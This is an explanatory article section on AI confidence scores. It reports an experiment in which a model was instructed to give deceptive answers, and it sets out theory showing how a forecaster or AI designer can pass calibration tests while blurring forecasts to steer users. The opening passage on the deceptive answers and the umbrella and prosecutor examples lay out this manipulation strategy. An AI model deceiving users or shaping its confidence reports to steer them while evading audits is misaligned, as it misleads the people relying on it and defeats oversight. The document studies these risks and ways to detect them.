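The model was less committed to its deceptive answers than to its other answers, unless the researchers asked for certainty. Its belief in them fell much further than its commitment did, so it rated them as easier to defend than to believe. Asking for certainty nearly doubled its commitment but left its belief almost unchanged.

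The researchers showed the model its false answers to the dilemmas in a new conversation, without the instruction to lie. It still rated them almost certainly incorrect, so the instruction alone does not explain the low belief ratings.

Commitment also seems related to how persuasive an answer is. Students compared pairs of deceptive answers to the same question, without seeing any ratings, and chose the one more likely to influence their own thinking. After the researchers left out ties and pairs with equal ratings, students had picked the answer with the higher commitment rating in 37 of 47 choices (78%). The answers in each pair came from two versions of the model, one of them trained to favour unethical options, so they may have differed in other ways that mattered to readers. Asad and colleagues therefore describe the result as an association, not an effect of commitment.

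The wording of the question behind a confidence score could therefore matter a lot. For the false answers that were meant to seem honest, a display based on commitment would show the user 44%, while one based on belief would show 7%. A company that wanted people to accept its AI's answers could choose the commitment score and still accurately describe it as the model's own rating of its confidence.

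## Forecasts that pass a calibration test and still steer

A user who can't reward an AI for accuracy could check its record and follow its forecasts only while they are well calibrated. In *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion*, Jain and Perchet (2026) work out what a self-interested expert can gain under such a check. Each day, the expert knows the true probability of an event and announces a forecast. The user decides what to do, then learns whether the event happened. He doesn't know what process generates the events or how the expert chooses her forecasts. With a chatbot, the forecast would be the confidence score, and the decision would be whether to accept the answer.

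The user calculates the expected calibration error described in the opening section, grouping days by the exact forecast. After T days, the expert passes if

Σ (n(f)/T) × |r(f) − f| ≤ ε.

Here n(f) is the number of days on which she announced the forecast f, r(f) is how often the event occurred on those days, and ε is the error the user tolerates. (Jain and Perchet's measure of distance makes each gap about 1.4 times as large, which doesn't affect the example below.) While the expert passes, the user takes her forecasts at face value. When she fails, he stops following them until she passes again, which leaves her worse off.

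In the paper's example, each day has an 80% chance of having the same weather as the day before. An honest forecaster therefore announces an 80% chance of rain after a rainy day and a 20% chance after a dry one. Jain and Perchet compare three sets of forecasts for the same ten days.

| Forecasts | Rain on the five days with the higher forecast | Rain on the five days with the lower forecast | Result when ε is 0.1 |
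|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 20% (truthful) | 4 days | 1 day | Pass |
| 60% and 40% (blurred) | 3 days | 2 days | Pass |
| 100% and 0% (extreme) | 4 days | 1 day | Fail |

To produce the blurred forecasts, the expert announces 60% on two-thirds of the days when rain is likely and one-third of the days when it isn't. Over 300 days, that means 60% forecasts on 100 likely days and 50 unlikely ones. It rains on about 80 of those likely days and 10 of the unlikely ones, which is 90 days out of 150, or 60%.

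The blurred forecasts are a mean-preserving contraction of the truthful ones. The expert has merged some forecasts into their average, so they are less spread out but have the same overall mean. Jain and Perchet prove that, in the long run, a calibrated expert can produce mean-preserving contractions of the truthful forecasts and nothing else. She can't regularly announce 90%, because no group of days has that much rain, but she can announce 50% every day knowing only the long-run average. Jain and Perchet also cite a 1998 proof by Foster and Vohra that a forecaster who knows nothing about a process can still produce calibrated forecasts of it, so passing the test is poor evidence of expertise.

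### Renting umbrellas on three days in four

Suppose the expert also rents out umbrellas. Renting one leaves the user 0.4 better off if it rains and 0.6 worse off if it doesn't, so the user breaks even when the chance of rain is 60% and rents whenever the forecast is at least that high.

With truthful forecasts, he rents on the 50 days in every 100 that have an 80% forecast. It rains on 40 of them, so his average gain over all 100 days is (40 × 0.4 − 10 × 0.6)/100 = 0.1.

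The expert can do better by merging all 50 of these days with half of the 20% days and announcing 60% for all 75. It rains on 40 + 5 = 45 of them, so the forecast is perfectly calibrated. The user now rents on 75 days instead of 50, and his average gain is (45 × 0.4 − 30 × 0.6)/100 = 0, the same as if he never looked at a forecast and never rented.

No calibrated forecasts would make him rent more often. Let x be the share of days on which he rents. The forecasts on those days must average at least 60%, the forecasts on other days can't be below 20%, and all the forecasts together must average 50%. So 0.6x + 0.2(1 − x) can't exceed 0.5, which means x can't exceed 0.75.

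In earlier experiments, people who learned that an AI was overconfident could discount its scores. This user has no overconfidence to correct for, because it rains on 60% of the days with a 60% forecast. Even if he knew exactly how the expert merged the days, he couldn't tell from the forecast which kind of day it was.

He could protect himself by demanding more than a break-even forecast, provided the expert knew his rule and adapted to it. If he insisted on 70%, she could mix fewer unlikely days in with the likely ones, and he would rent on 60% of days for an average gain of 0.06. If he insisted on 80%, she could do no better than tell the truth. But to set the right threshold, he would have to know how good her information is, because if he insisted on 85%, he would never rent.

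The user's belief is accurate on average, but he rents even on the 25 merged unlikely days, when the expert's evidence supports only 20%. She has steered him without stating a false probability. A designer who replaces confidence scores with a label such as "high confidence" also merges forecasts, and could choose the label's cut-off to steer users in the same way.

### Persuading someone who knows the method

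Economists call this kind of influence Bayesian persuasion. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) introduced it in *Bayesian Persuasion* with the example of a prosecutor who wants convictions and a judge who wants correct verdicts. Out of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty, and the judge convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. An investigation that revealed everything would lead to 30 convictions. The prosecutor instead designs one that points to guilt for all 30 guilty defendants and for 30 of the 70 innocent ones. When it points to guilt, the chance that the defendant is guilty is exactly 50%, so the judge convicts all 60.

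The judge knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation, and convicting is still a best response to its results. But she gets 70 verdicts right, the same number she would get by acquitting everyone.

This works only because the prosecutor has to choose the investigation in advance and report its result honestly. If he could change the result, he would always report guilt and the judge would ignore him. Jain and Perchet's main theorem is that a calibration test can replace this commitment. In the long run, the expert's highest possible average payoff is the same as if she had committed to a forecasting rule in advance. For the umbrella seller, that means rentals on 75% of days. Announcing the 60% forecast more often would make her fail the test, which keeps that forecast believable. The agent in the Confidence Game sends miscalibrated reports, which a long enough record could expose,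 but this expert's record contains no such error.

The theorem assumes that the expert knows the true probabilities, that these take a limited number of values, and that she cares about her long-run average payoff. The process must be stationary and ergodic, which roughly means that its statistics don't drift and that one long record reveals them. The user must see every outcome, and his tolerance for error must shrink as the record grows, but slowly enough that an honest expert rarely fails the test through bad luck. The penalty for failing must also exceed about 2.4 times the largest payoff at stake, or the expert might prefer to fail sometimes.

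Chatbots don't fit these assumptions well. People's questions change over time, and the lack of feedback described earlier would probably give a self-interested designer more freedom, because false scores could also go unnoticed.

Jain and Perchet also apply the theorem to a financial platform that benefits from both a good reputation and the time users spend on it. Precise forecasts improve its reputation, but vague ones make users stay longer to look for more information. The true chance of a good market is always 95% or 5%, but for some weightings of the two goals, the platform does best by announcing 85% or 15%. When the true chance is 95%, it announces 85% eight times out of nine and 15% the other time.

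Most of these forecasts express feigned doubt, and they pass the calibration test. An agent paid per task had little reason to understate its confidence, but a platform paid for users' attention may have good reason to do so.

### Penalties and tolerances

*Costly miscalibration* (Guo and Shmaya, 2021) shows that a regulator who punishes miscalibration more heavily can help the company instead of its customers. In the model, the company is a platform that recommends products with an algorithm customers can't see. It pays a penalty equal to λ times the average distance between its forecasts and the truth.

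In one of their examples, a quarter of the products are good. A customer gains 1 from buying a good product and loses 1 from buying a bad one, so he buys only if the product has at least a 50% chance of being good. The platform earns 1 from each sale. Without a penalty, it would recommend everything, so customers ignore it and never buy. With a penalty, in the platform's best outcome, it marks half the products "50%" and the rest "0%", and both forecasts are accurate.

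| Penalty rate (λ) | Customers who buy when they see "50%" | Products sold | Customers' average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | n/a | 0% | 0 |
| 1 | 50% | 25% | 0 |
| 2 or more | 100% | 50% | 0 |

When λ is 1, customers can't buy every time, because the platform would then profit from putting "50%" on too many products. A higher penalty removes that incentive, so customers can safely buy every time. This doubles the platform's sales, but customers still only break even. Other outcomes are possible in this model, including one in which customers ignore every forecast. But Guo and Shmaya show that if the penalty is high enough and each side assumes as far as possible that the other is rational, the platform gets its best outcome in nearly all games of this kind. The penalty must also rise steeply enough even for small errors.

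Penalties for miscalibration do prevent outright false forecasts, which are a real problem. The property website Redfin defined a "hot home" as one with at least a 70% chance of an accepted offer within two weeks. Guo and Shmaya tracked 2,150 of these homes in Cook County, Illinois, in 2018, and only 53.1% had an accepted offer in that time, a gap that a calibration test would have detected.

Real tests also have to tolerate some error. In *Persuasive Calibration*, Feng and Tang (2025) work out how a designer would use that tolerance if users still took every forecast at face value. When the designer's payoff depends only on the forecast and the user's response to it, the forecasts that are best for the designer are too high at the top of the scale, too low at the bottom, and accurate in the middle.

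In the umbrella example, if the calibration test allows an average error of 2 percentage points, the expert can announce 60% on 80 days out of 100, though it rains on only 57.5% of those days. The user then loses 0.02 a day on average, so he would be better off ignoring her. If the test allows an error of 10 points, she can announce 60% every day, and he always rents and loses 0.1 a day on average. GPT-3.5's internal confidence had a calibration error of 10.4 points in the exam experiment described earlier, so a test lenient enough to pass that model would also pass this expert if she announced 60% every day.

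### What calibration guarantees

Perfect calibration does protect the user from doing worse than if he ignored the forecasts. Jain and Perchet prove that someone who makes the best choice for each calibrated forecast will have no regret in the long run, meaning that for any given forecast, no single action taken every time would have earned him more. On the 75 days with a 60% forecast, the umbrella user gets an average of 0 whether he rents or not. On the 25 days with a 20% forecast, he would have lost an average of 0.4 by renting.

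But regret compares his choices with other responses to the same forecasts, so it leaves out the 0.1 he would have gained from truthful ones. The guarantee therefore limits how badly he can do, but it doesn't ensure that he gains anything from what the expert knows.

Tang, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Persuasive Prediction via Decision Calibration*, show that a weaker condition gives a similar guarantee. Under decision calibration, forecasts only have to be right on average across the cases where they lead the user to take the same action. An expert could announce 90% on half of the 80% days and 70% on the other half. Both numbers would be wrong, but they would average 80% and both would lead the user to rent, so she would pass. If the average error is at most ε, the user can't gain more than 2L|A|ε by consistently replacing one action with another, where |A| is the number of actions and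 L is how strongly his payoff depends on the outcome.

Tang and colleagues also show that the designer doesn't need to know the true probabilities. Their algorithm uses past data to find decision-calibrated forecasts that serve the designer nearly as well as the best such forecasts would. The amount of data it needs doesn't grow with the number of possible situations. With a single user, it does as well as a designer who knew the whole distribution and chose from the same set of forecasting methods. Their examples are well-meant, such as a power company that forecasts strain on the grid to encourage people to save energy, but the method doesn't depend on the designer's motives.

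Jain and Perchet show that ignoring the stated numbers and learning from results can backfire if the user responds to each forecast with the action that has worked best after that forecast so far. In their example, the user has four actions and the expert has two forecasts, "low" and "high". She uses them honestly for the first half of the game, then swaps them. The long record of honest forecasts makes the user slow to adapt. The expert's average payoff rises from 2 to about 2.55, while the user's falls from 6.4 with honest forecasts to 5.0. If "low" had been a stated 20%, a calibration test would have exposed the swap, because by the end the event would have occurred after nearly half of the "low" forecasts.

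### Measures that would reveal the blurring

Other measures can distinguish blurred forecasts from truthful ones. The AUC, the usual measure of discrimination, is the probability that a random rainy day had a higher forecast than a random dry one, with ties counted as half. Sharpness is how widely the forecasts vary, measured here by their variance. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for no rain). It is a proper scoring rule, and lower scores are better.

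| Forecasts in the long run | Calibrated | User rents | User's average gain | AUC | Sharpness | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 20% (truthful) | Yes | 50% of days | 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| 60% and 20% (best for the seller) | Yes | 75% of days | 0 | 0.65 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| 60% and 40% | Yes | 50% of days | 0 | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.24 |
| 50% every day | Yes | Never | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 |
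| 100% and 0% | No | 50% of days | 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

The blurred forecasts do worse than the truthful ones on all three measures. The extreme forecasts in the last row have the highest sharpness even though they fail the calibration test, so sharpness should be used only to compare forecasts that are already calibrated. A forecaster who fails the test can still be more useful than one who passes. The extreme forecasts lead the user to rent on the same days as the truthful ones and have a better Brier score than any of the blurred ones.

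An auditor who saw only an AUC of 0.65 couldn't tell whether the expert was hiding information or didn't have any more. To detect blurring, the auditor would also need a benchmark, such as a rival forecaster's score or, for an AI, the model's confidence before anyone adjusted it. A company that publishes only its adjusted scores gives outsiders no such benchmark.

The user could also detect blurring by testing calibration separately within groups of cases. If he sorted the 75 days with a 60% forecast by the previous day's weather, he would find rain on 80% of the days that followed rain and 20% of those that followed a dry day. But he would need to know which fact to sort by. The human-aligned scores that Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez proposed apply the same idea to the user's own confidence, which may reflect facts he couldn't list.

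Paying for accuracy, as in the previous section, works better alongside a calibration test. Suppose the expert pays a penalty equal to the squared error of each forecast and earns a fee for each rental. Without the test, announcing 60% on a 20% day adds 0.4² = 0.16 to her average penalty, so she stays honest only if the fee is below that. If she also has to stay calibrated, she must lower two 80% forecasts to 60% for each 20% forecast she raises. Together, these changes add 2 × 0.2² + 0.4² = 0.24, so blurring is profitable only if the fee is higher than that. Jain and Perchet leave open the general question of which tests would make truthful forecasting the best strategy.

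### Experiments on persuasion

These results are theoretical, and there seems to be no published experiment in which people rely on a forecaster who must pass a calibration test and profits from blurring the forecasts. The closest experiments are on Bayesian persuasion, where receivers usually see the sender's rule for choosing messages instead of a record of past forecasts.

*Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2021) reports an experiment in which 384 students played a game with one red ball and two blue ones. The receiver earned $2 for correctly guessing the colour of a randomly drawn ball, and the sender earned $2 whenever the receiver guessed red. In the version closest to the prosecutor's problem, the sender had to stick to a rule that the receiver could see. In theory, the sender's best rule is to send the message "red" whenever the ball is red and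 half the time when it is blue.

Receivers were more likely to guess red when the message was stronger evidence of a red ball, but they differed in how much evidence they needed. Senders could therefore earn more by revealing somewhat more than the theoretical optimum. If umbrella users varied in the same way, the seller would probably blur the forecasts less and leave them some of the benefit. But the senders in this version revealed less than the theory predicts, with a correlation of 0.34 instead of 0.50 between the ball's colour and an ideal receiver's guess.

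People came closer to the theory in a simpler game. Nguyen (2017), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, let senders choose from only four strategies and showed participants how much each strategy had earned on average. Over 80 paid rounds with 84 participants, receivers behaved as the theory predicted 91% of the time, and senders chose the best strategy more often as they gained experience. Fréchette and colleagues describe an experiment by Au and Li in which senders directly chose the probabilities that receivers would end up believing, which is closer to issuing a forecast. The results were partly inconsistent with the standard theory.

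None of these receivers had to judge a forecaster from past results. Even over a hundred days with a 60% forecast, the observed rate of rain could differ from 60% by ten points through chance alone, so in practice an auditor would have to run the calibration test on behalf of chatbot users.
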